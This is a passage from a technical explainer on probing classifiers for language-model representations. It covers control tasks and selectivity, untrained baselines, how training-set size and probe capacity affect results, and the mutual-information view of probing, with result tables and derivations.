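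Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on parts of speech with little loss of real accuracy, but on dependency edges it substantially lowered real accuracy. Hewitt and Liang take the first result as a sign that real parts of speech require fewer examples than random labels. This is plausible, since a probe can extend what it learns about some nouns to others. But control accuracy can also fall without any change in the probe's ability to memorise. A sample of 400 sentences contains far fewer word types than the full set, so more held-out tokens belong to types the probe has not seen, and even a perfect look-up table does worse.

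Later work on other languages and another network broadly supports the advice to use small probes. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried more than 10,000 settings for perceptrons that predicted parts of speech in English, French and Spanish from the vectors of multilingual BERT, a language model. They judged the probes by selectivity and by a related criterion that randomises the representation instead of the labels. Smaller probes and a little weight decay usually helped by both measures, but not always. Without weight decay, for instance, probes with one hidden layer of 40 units did better. Stopping before about 24,000 training steps could also harm a probe. Hewitt and Liang had also found that each method worked only within a narrow range of settings, so a researcher can't assume that one fixed size or penalty will make a probe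 selective.

### Selectivity can reverse a comparison

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers using selectivity. They also included a baseline that passed ELMo's trained, context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

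| Representation | Linear: real accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Perceptron: real accuracy | Perceptron: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher accuracy with both probes, but the second layer has higher selectivity with both, and by a wider margin. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the input, which makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for. Knowing the word helps a great deal in guessing its part of speech, so probes may be more accurate on the first layer without finding a better representation of parts of speech there.

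The perceptron was slightly more accurate on the untrained baseline than on ELMo's second layer. The linear probe's control accuracy was also higher on the baseline, at 75.7% compared with 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity, and must therefore be using something that ELMo learned.

This inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a layer can have higher selectivity as a result of losing information. For example, if one layer stores both the exact word and its part of speech, and another stores only the part of speech, both represent parts of speech equally well and allow perfect accuracy on the real task. The second layer still has much higher selectivity, because a probe can't tell "dog" from "cat" there, as the control task requires. Hewitt is suitably cautious about the comparison of ELMo's layers, writing that the result "does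 not confirm this hypothesis; it merely reopens the question".

The reversal also does not extend to every task. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was both more accurate on the first layer (89.7% against 84.5%) and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2). Some differences in accuracy are also too small to rank the layers. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a perceptron with two hidden layers. With one random starting point, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%; with another, the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%.

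### What the control score depends on

Control accuracy depends partly on the representation, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. The probe does have to learn the labels itself, but it also has to recognise each word, and some representations make that easier than others. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the same perceptron reached a control accuracy of 96.3% on ELMo's context-free word vectors, 91.9% on the first contextual layer and 89.4% on the second. On the context-free vectors, its accuracy on the real task was only 93.7%, so its selectivity was −2.6.

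Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) found that this dependence can make two sensible checks give contradictory results. They compared ordinary probes with a method that trains a sequence of vectors placed before the text, so that the language model GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. To see how much each method could learn on its own, they applied both to the trained GPT-2 and to a copy whose weights were all random.

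| Method | Real task, trained | Control task, trained | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Perceptron probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But its accuracy on the random network is barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. All three methods did much worse on the control task when the network had random weights. The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment had instead made memorisation easier, but it had kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas the random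 GPT-2 had no trained weights.

Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when a researcher compares two ordinary probes on the same representation. A difference in selectivity between two representations reflects both how well each encodes the property and how well each preserves word identity.

### What low selectivity shows

High control accuracy shows that a probe can memorise labels for word types, but not that it did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech although it could learn only 71.2% of the random labels. A probe can therefore reach that score without the perceptron's full ability to memorise, and the perceptron may have found the same solution as the linear probe.

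*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a perceptron and interprets a negative difference as a sign that the perceptron's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For Hewitt and Liang's probes, the difference is 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5, yet the perceptron was more accurate on the real task. The difference is negative almost entirely because the perceptron was also more accurate on the control task. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, more cautiously takes low selectivity to mean that one can't tell what the probe has exploited.

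High selectivity is also ambiguous, because real parts of speech are easier to memorise than random tags. Words of the same class tend to have similar vectors, so a probe too weak to learn arbitrary labels might still learn which tag goes with each cluster of similar words. Voita and Titov's 93.7% accuracy on context-free vectors gives a rough idea of how well a probe can do this way. Those vectors are the same in every sentence, so the probe can only have used the word itself, including its spelling and its similarity to other words.

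Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence by training ten linear probes and ten perceptrons and comparing their errors. The perceptrons were better at separating nouns from adjectives, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank labels "rental" as an adjective. But they often labelled a singular proper noun that ends in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the perceptron detects the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combines them into a distinction that ELMo does not encode. Pimentel and colleagues object that the perceptron is more accurate overall, so a researcher who relies on the linear probe will misread the representation more often. Neither argument is conclusive, since the same errors could occur if ELMo itself encoded "Systems" as plural.

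Pimentel and colleagues also question choosing probes for high selectivity. Knowing a language involves memorising many facts about individual words, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for doing the same. They add that the control task removes ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control. The first objection is strongest against selectivity as a general standard for good probes. It is weaker if the aim is Hewitt and Liang's, to find out whether the network or the probe learned those facts.

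### Properties of larger units

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Sentences rarely recur, so if each one receives a random label, almost no held-out sentence will have appeared in training, and held-out accuracy will stay near chance even for a probe with very large capacity.

Researchers can still adapt the method if they can name another recurring feature that a probe might exploit. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed for statistics of two-word and three-word sequences, and gave each distinct sequence its own random value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines states from successive positions in a language model's written reasoning, where a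 probe might score well just by recognising the position. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual state. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Such a control only covers the feature the researcher thought of, so a probe could still be exploiting a different one.

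A simpler safeguard, which Conneau and colleagues used for verb tense, is to test the probe only on words that were absent from its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a character occurs in a word, does the same and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary. Memorising the labels of whole words does not help a probe on words it has never seen. The approach works less well for parts of speech, because words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any text, and each could appear only in the training data or only in the test data. It also does not stop a probe from learning a rule of its own that applies to new words, and a probe with more capacity can learn more complicated rules.

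## How does the number of training examples change the result?

Even a probe that can learn a complicated rule needs examples to learn it from. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) varied the number of examples and found that it largely determined how a network with random weights compared with a trained one.

### Trained and untrained encoders

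Zhang and Bowman trained LSTM encoders on English–German translation, language modelling, autoencoding and skip-thought, in which the network predicts a neighbouring sentence. They kept the type of text and the architecture as similar as they could across these tasks, so that differences in the probes' scores would reflect the task each encoder was trained on. Their untrained baseline was an encoder whose weights, including its word embeddings, were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

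The probes were perceptrons with 1,000 hidden units that predicted either a word's part of speech or its supertag, a combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) label that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb's supertag, for example, indicates that the verb takes one noun phrase on its right and another on its left. There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 parts of speech, and choosing between them usually requires looking at more of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled training sentences, on a random 10%, and on a random 1%, or roughly 400 sentences.

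For each encoder, the table gives the accuracy for the better of its two recurrent layers. The translation encoder was trained on 5 million sentences and the other trained encoders on 63 million. The last row gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data, without using any vectors.

| Representation | Part of speech: 100% | 10% | 1% | Supertag: 100% | 10% | 1% |
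|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 95.6 | 94.0 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| Language model, forward only | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.6 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
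| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the probe training data, the bidirectional language model beat the untrained encoder by only 3.1 points on parts of speech and 7.8 on supertags. With 1% of that data, the gaps grew to 20.3 and 21.9 points. The language model's lead over translation does not come from its larger training set, since a version trained on 1 million sentences still scored 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags with all the probe data.

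A researcher who used only the full dataset might conclude that training the encoder adds little to what its architecture provides. With only the smallest dataset, the same researcher might conclude that the untrained encoder's vectors contain less information than the words themselves, because the probe did worse on them than the most-frequent-tag rule. With 1% of the data, the probe did better on the untrained encoder's word embeddings (79.5% on parts of speech) than on its recurrent layers. Those layers add context, but with so few examples the extra information mostly made the tags harder to learn.

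The untrained baseline also helps to interpret differences between layers. In most of the trained encoders, probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from the first recurrent layer than from the second. The untrained encoder showed the same pattern, so Zhang and Bowman attribute it to the architecture rather than to the task the other encoders were trained on.

### Why a random network preserves the words

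Random weights scramble the input but preserve information about it. Every word in the vocabulary starts with its own random embedding, and two different embeddings will almost certainly remain different after passing through the same weights. A probe with enough training examples can therefore learn to recognise the word.

Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM also retains some context. Its weights are small and its biases are zero, so each gate's weighted sum is close to zero and its value is close to 0.5. At each step, the memory keeps about half of its previous contents and adds a scrambled version of the new word. If we ignore the further mixing caused by the recurrent weights, the previous word is present at half strength, the one before it at a quarter, and so on.

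Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, the probes memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test whether the vectors made this possible, they trained more probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words. These probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained encoder. If tagging depended only on identifying the neighbouring words, the untrained encoders should also have been best for tagging. They were not, so the trained encoders' vectors must contain useful information beyond word identity.

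Engineers have long used the fact that random networks preserve information about their inputs. In reservoir computing, which Zhang and Bowman mention as a precedent, they fix a random recurrent network and train only a classifier on its outputs, for tasks such as speech recognition. Other architectures may preserve less information, or preserve it in a form that is harder for a probe to extract, as Li and colleagues' low scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2 suggest. An untrained baseline should therefore have the same architecture as the network under study.

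### Learning curves can cross

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out performance against the number of training examples. In an invented example, representation A has one number that separates nouns from other words quite well but has lost the context needed for ambiguous words. Representation B keeps every word and its neighbours in scrambled form.

| Training examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
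|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 84% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on B | 55% | 76% | 92% | 98% |

A study with 1,000 examples would find representation A better by 12 points, and a study with 10,000 would find representation B better by 2. Both results would be correct for the number of examples used. A probe trained on a small dataset performs better with a representation that makes the property easy to learn, while a probe trained on a large dataset performs better with one that contains more of the relevant information.

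In Zhang and Bowman's supertag results, the ranking of two models reversed as the probe's training data increased. With 1% of the data, the forward language model beat the untrained encoder by 76.2% to 62.0%. With all of it, the untrained encoder was slightly ahead, at 85.3% to 84.9%. This is probably because the forward model has seen only the words to the left, while the untrained encoder reads the sentence in both directions. More training examples cannot give the probe the context to the right that the forward model lacks.

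The performance of probes on recent language models also depends on the amount of training data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 90 training examples, the probe on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.894 and the one on the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.882. With 900 examples, the smaller model's probe scored 0.948 and the larger model's scored 0.957. The differences between the two models are small and may be due to chance. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), probes on larger models often seemed to need fewer positive examples, and the effect was clearest with one to ten positive examples.

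The latter study also found that using a language model to double the number of positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using the model to multiply them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

Reports of a probe's accuracy should therefore state the number of training examples, and two accuracies are comparable only if the probes were trained on the same number. Even then, the ranking may change at other training set sizes. One alternative is online coding, which adds up the probe's losses as the training set grows.

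### Linear probes can also overfit

Researchers often choose linear probes for their low capacity, but whether a probe can memorise its training set also depends on the size of that set. Suppose a linear probe trains on n vectors of d numbers each, with two possible labels. It classifies them all correctly if its weights w make w·h equal +1 for every vector h with one label and −1 for every vector with the other. This gives n equations with d unknowns. If n is at most d and the vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the equations always have a solution, so the probe can classify every training example correctly even if the labels are random.

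Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 extends this result to larger n. It assumes that the vectors are in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. As stated in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), the number of labellings that a linear boundary through the origin can produce is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. For four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings.

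Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ, the total number of labellings, gives the fraction of labellings that a linear boundary can produce. This fraction equals the probability that n−1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d−1 heads. If n is at most d, it is 1. If n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, and getting d−1 heads or fewer is exactly as likely as getting d or more, so a linear boundary can produce half of all labellings.

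In high dimensions, the fraction of labellings that a linear boundary can produce drops abruptly around n = 2d, where n is the number of points and d the number of dimensions. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) calls this the separability threshold. With 5,376 dimensions, a linear boundary can produce nearly every labelling of 10,000 points in general position but almost none of the labellings of 11,500. A probe with a bias term effectively has one extra dimension.

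Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were far past this threshold, with vectors of 1,024 numbers and nearly 40,000 training sentences, but probes on large language models often are not. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR* that the representation can have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, and that a linear boundary can often separate the classes almost perfectly.

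Perfect training accuracy in this regime doesn't indicate how accurate a probe will be on new examples, where accuracy can be far lower. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained probes on 2,625 cases, using vectors of 5,376 numbers from a language model that was choosing between two routes through a graph. Several auxiliary probes, which had to pick out states along those routes, were right 80% to 93% of the time on the training graphs but only 24% to 31% on new ones. These probes chose among several candidates and had restricted weight matrices, so Cover's formula does not apply to them directly.

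Cover's theorem also can't by itself explain why untrained networks make strong baselines, although *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) uses it that way. The theorem concerns how many labellings of a given set of points a boundary can fit. To predict the function of new proteins, the random vectors must preserve information related to each protein's function, just as the random LSTM preserves the identity of words. Real representations may also violate the theorem's assumption of general position. If the vectors vary in only k directions, for example, a linear probe can fit no more labellings than it could in k dimensions.

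A probe can learn a real pattern even when its input has more dimensions than there are training examples. The tool-calling probes scored above 0.81 on test data for all six language models after training on just 90 examples. However, many boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, and the training data alone do not show which will work on new ones. No finite weights minimize the usual logistic loss in this case, because multiplying a perfect probe's weights and bias by ten always lowers the loss.

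Gao and colleagues therefore add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and choose λ by testing several values on separate validation data. They compared this with a fixed penalty on six language models and six datasets. Tuning raised held-out accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across layers, but the gains varied. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on a hate-speech dataset and from 93.7% to 94.4% on one about cities. If two representations are compared using a single fixed penalty, the result may therefore partly reflect how well the penalty suits each one.

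### How much data does a comparison need?

A difference in held-out accuracy may also be due to chance. In *DirectProbe* (2021), ten runs of the same classifier on the same representation differed by as much as 4 to 7 points on a task with 4,282 training examples and 457 test examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how much data a comparison needs.

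To compare two probes, the researcher first runs them on a small pilot dataset and measures the gap G between their accuracies. The researcher then looks for a training set large enough to bring each probe within G/2 of the best accuracy its kind of probe can reach. If the pilot gap equals the gap between those best accuracies, two errors smaller than G/2 can't reverse the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues take the required size from a standard bound in learning theory. Let F be a finite set of possible probes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probe in F that does best on n training examples has a true accuracy within √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n) of the best in F, where |F| is the number of probes in the set. Setting this margin equal to G/2 gives

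n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / G².

Halving the gap requires four times as much data. The bound assumes that training finds the probe that best fits the training data and that the examples are independent, which is doubtful for words from the same sentence. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁸.

They then checked whether the recommended sizes gave enough statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. The usual target is 0.8. They used McNemar's test, which takes only the test examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right and checks whether one probe gets more of them right than chance would explain. To estimate power, they repeated the test on random samples of the test data and counted how often the result was significant. The table shows three of their comparisons, each with pilots of several sizes. "Swapped words" is the task of detecting whether two adjacent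 words have changed places.

| Comparison | Gap in the pilots (points) | Recommended training examples | Training examples that gave enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy further trained on scrambled text, swapped words | 8.8–14.9 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe, verb tense | 0.9–4.9 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and perceptron on BERT, swapped words | 0.7–2.2 | 801,472–7,757,460 | Not enough at about 65,600 |

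In the first two comparisons, every recommendation was sufficient but at least nine times larger than necessary. They were also unstable. The figure of 4.6 million came from one of the larger pilots, in which the gap happened to be only 0.9 points. Zhu and colleagues say the third comparison "collapses", meaning that there is too little evidence of any difference between the probes. In that case, they say, a recommended size is meaningless.

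The formula's guarantee also depends on a miscount of the possible probes, |F|. For a linear probe on vectors of D numbers, Zhu and colleagues take |F| to be 2³² × (D + 1), because each of the D + 1 weights is a 32-bit number. But each weight can vary independently, so the correct count is 2 to the power of 32(D + 1). For the smallest pilot in the first comparison, with D = 768, this raises the recommended number of examples from 22,263 to about 7.9 million. The published figures are therefore better understood as a rule of thumb, supported by the power tests but not by the bound.

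The method also assumes that the gap in the pilot resembles the gap at full size, which can be wrong when learning curves cross. On supertags, a pilot with 1% of Zhang and Bowman's data would have shown the forward language model 14 points ahead of the untrained encoder. For a gap that large, the method requires relatively little extra data, but the lead disappeared with the full dataset.

### Can a probe be too small to have memorised the labels?

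If a probe can store far less information than its training labels contain, it can't have memorised them all. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this idea to derive a bound on accuracy. They probed language models for the answers to logic puzzles before the models had written any reasoning, and wanted to show that the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. Their probe consisted of a linear classifier, trainable embeddings for a few special tokens, and a small adjustment to the network's embedding layer.

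Suppose the N training labels are independent coin flips, the network contains no information about them, and the trained probe can store at most P bits. The uncertainty about the labels starts at N bits. The probe's predictions can depend on the labels only through what the probe has stored, so knowing the predictions removes at most P bits and leaves at least N − P.

The remaining uncertainty also has an upper limit, which depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe gets a label right with probability a, then by Fano's inequality the uncertainty left about that label is at most

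h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The curve of h bends downwards, so averaging h over the labels gives at most h(a), where a is now the average accuracy. The total remaining uncertainty is therefore at most N × h(a). Combining the two limits gives N − P ≤ N × h(a), or

1 − h(a) ≤ P/N.

Another standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that 1 − h(a) is at least (2/ln 2)(a − ½)². Substituting this and solving for a gives

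a ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N).

If the probe can store one bit for every 100 labels, its expected training accuracy is at most 55.9%. At one bit for every ten labels, the limit is 68.6%. Above about 0.72 bits per label, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the accuracy.

The bound is hard to apply to real probes. The logic puzzles had 20,000 training examples, and 1,250 weights of 16 bits each are enough to store one bit for each example. The linear classifier alone had more weights than that, because the representations of Qwen2.5-7B, the main model studied, contain several thousand numbers. The bound therefore restricts the probe only if the weights' effective capacity is much smaller than their storage size.

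The bound also applies only to labels that nobody could predict from the input. When labels are predictable, a probe may reach high training accuracy by learning a short rule, so high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network's existing parameters contain significant information about the labels, as Zhang and colleagues argue it does. In the earlier example with two numbers, u and v, a perceptron with nine weights and biases, which take up 144 bits at 16 bits each, can tell whether exactly one of the two numbers is 1. The bound would limit a probe of this size to about 50.7% accuracy on a million coin-flip labels, yet the perceptron labels a million examples of this property perfectly. The network only has to pass on u and v, without computing the property.

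Testing a probe on an untrained network can reveal some of these rules. Zhang and colleagues report that their probe, applied to a randomly initialised network, was about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The difference was within four points on 13 of the 16 tasks, but larger on the other three, which were versions of MuseD. This task gives premises such as "All S are Q" and asks which of four relations holds between two terms. Guessing gives 25%, but the probe on the random network scored 57.2% on the easiest version, 55.0% on the medium one and 35.3% on the hardest.

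The probe may have used the wording of the premises. In the easy and medium versions, every premise is needed for the answer, so, for example, the answer can't be a negative relation if none of them contains "not". The hardest version adds irrelevant premises, which would make this cue less reliable and could explain the lower score.

The trained network scored 100%, 100% and 89.1% on the same three versions, so the shortcut available in the random network explains only part of its success. The trained network may have computed the answers, or it may have represented the premises in a way that let the probe learn a better rule of its own. Results from a random network can't rule out the second explanation, because such a rule could depend on how the trained network represents the premises.

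## If a probe measures information, why not use the most powerful one?

Researchers who use control tasks or limit probe size assume that a probe can succeed either by reading a property from the representation or by learning the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between the representation and the label, and conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex.

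### The case for the best-performing probe

Let T be the label and R the representation. In symbols, the mutual information between them is the label entropy H(T) minus H(T | R), the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

This definition does not involve a probe. It depends only on how common each label and representation is and on p(t | r), the true probability of label t given representation r. Researchers don't know these probabilities, so they train a probe to approximate them with q(t | r) and measure the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over the correct labels.

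For any label and representation, −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q). Averaged over all the cases that could occur, the first term on the right is H(T | R). The average of the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise. For example, if a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, and the probe gives these labels probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Replacing H(T | R) with H(T) − I(T; R) gives a decomposition that Zhu and Rudzicz use:

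cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

Suppose the label entropy is 3 bits, and two probes on the same representation have cross-entropies of 0.6 and 0.5 bits. Subtracting these from 3 gives estimates of 2.4 and 2.5 bits for the mutual information. Each estimate falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the true label distribution given the representation and the probe's prediction. Because this divergence is never negative, the true value is at least 2.5 bits, and the second probe gives the better estimate. The first probe's estimate is lower only because its divergence is 0.1 bits larger.

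On this view, a probe that "learns the task" is one whose probabilities approach the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask, as Hewitt and Liang do, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend the dichotomy using the same equation. A low cross-entropy can result from high mutual information or from a low divergence, which they interpret as the probe learning the task. For example, a representation with 2.6 bits of information and a probe that is off by 0.1 bits would give a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, and so would a representation with 2.5 bits and a perfect probe. Cross-entropy alone therefore can't be used to rank two representations. But this doesn't show that a powerful probe exaggerates the information in a representation, since even a perfect probe only brings the estimate up to the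 true value.

The disagreement is about what to measure. Hewitt and Liang want to know whether the network or the probe computed the property, and mutual information is the same in either case.

### What finite data do to the estimate

The lower bound applies to the cross-entropy averaged over all possible cases, which a researcher can only approximate with a test set. Pimentel and colleagues note that the approximation becomes exact as the number of test examples grows without limit. On a small test set, the measured cross-entropy can be too low by chance, so the estimated information can exceed the true value. Measuring cross-entropy on the training set would be worse, since the estimate for a probe that had memorised coin-flip labels would be almost one bit when the true value is zero.

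Too few training examples usually cause the opposite error, because the probe's probabilities remain far from the true ones. The estimate can even be negative, although mutual information can't be. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) gives an example with two independent variables. Each has three equally likely values, so the uncertainty about one is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and knowing the other doesn't reduce it. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to the value that matches the other variable and 0.25 to each of the remaining two. Its cross-entropy is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.667 bits, so the estimated information is 1.585 − 1.667 = −0.082 bits.

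Estimates also fell below zero in their experiments on English dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. This happened with few training examples for BERT and two related language models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The estimate for fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector, stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting on high-dimensional vectors.

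More capacity lets a probe match the true probabilities more closely, but the probe may need more examples to find that match. The best-performing probe is therefore not always the one with the most capacity. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 perceptrons of different sizes, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and evaluated it on separate test data.

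### The sentence and its representation hold the same information

Defining probing as the measurement of mutual information has an awkward consequence. If S is a sentence and f is any function of it, the data processing inequality states that

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Processing the sentence S can't add information about the label, because anyone who has S can compute f(S) and predict the label from that. A network is one such function, so its representations contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does.

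If the sentence can be recovered from the representation, the two amounts are equal. Recovering it means applying the inverse function f⁻¹, which can't add information either. Therefore

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S),

and since the first and last terms are the same, the middle one must equal them.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two words in context exactly the same vector. They argue that a coincidence is extremely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network could still map many sentences to one vector, as it would if all its weights were zero.

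*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models that predict the next word, almost surely map different prompts to different final vectors. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the prompts. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one, and the paper shows that any finite number of gradient descent steps preserves this.

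The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues checked real models by comparing the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. They also found no matches in models with weights rounded to four or eight bits. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions, so the uniqueness of BERT's vectors remains an assumption.

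Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text itself. Their algorithm works from left to right, running the model on candidates for each next token until the resulting vector matches the recorded one. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the vector at every position and the model's weights, whereas a probe has to learn from labelled vectors alone. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), each set of vectors has one correct source text, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

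If mutual information is the measure, the question of whether a network encodes syntax is therefore nearly trivial, because the network encodes as much syntax as its input text does. This is also true of an untrained network, since the theorem applies to random initial weights. If two networks both preserve the sentence, any difference between their estimated amounts of information must come from estimation error. The true amounts can differ when a representation lacks part of the input. For example, a decoder-only model's vector for a word is computed without the text that follows it.

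### Control functions and information gain

Vectors for word types also lack part of the input, namely the context. Pimentel and colleagues use them to ask how much information the context adds. A control function c transforms the representation before the probe sees it. Their control functions identify the word from its contextual vector and replace that vector with a fixed one for the word type. The information gain is the amount of information that this replacement removes:

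G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

The data processing inequality implies that G can't be negative. We can estimate G by training one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the word-type vectors, then subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. A control task instead keeps the vectors and changes the labels.

They applied this method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages, with two kinds of word-type vectors. One was fastText, which learns vectors from large amounts of text. The other, "one-hot", started with a random vector for each word type and adjusted it while training the probe. The table shows results in bits for five languages. The first three columns after training set size give the probes' cross-entropies on parts of speech.

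| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText, part of speech | Gain over fastText, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

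For part-of-speech labels, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the label entropy. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, and the largest was 12.2%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech tagging is a poor task for studying contextual representations because words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech.

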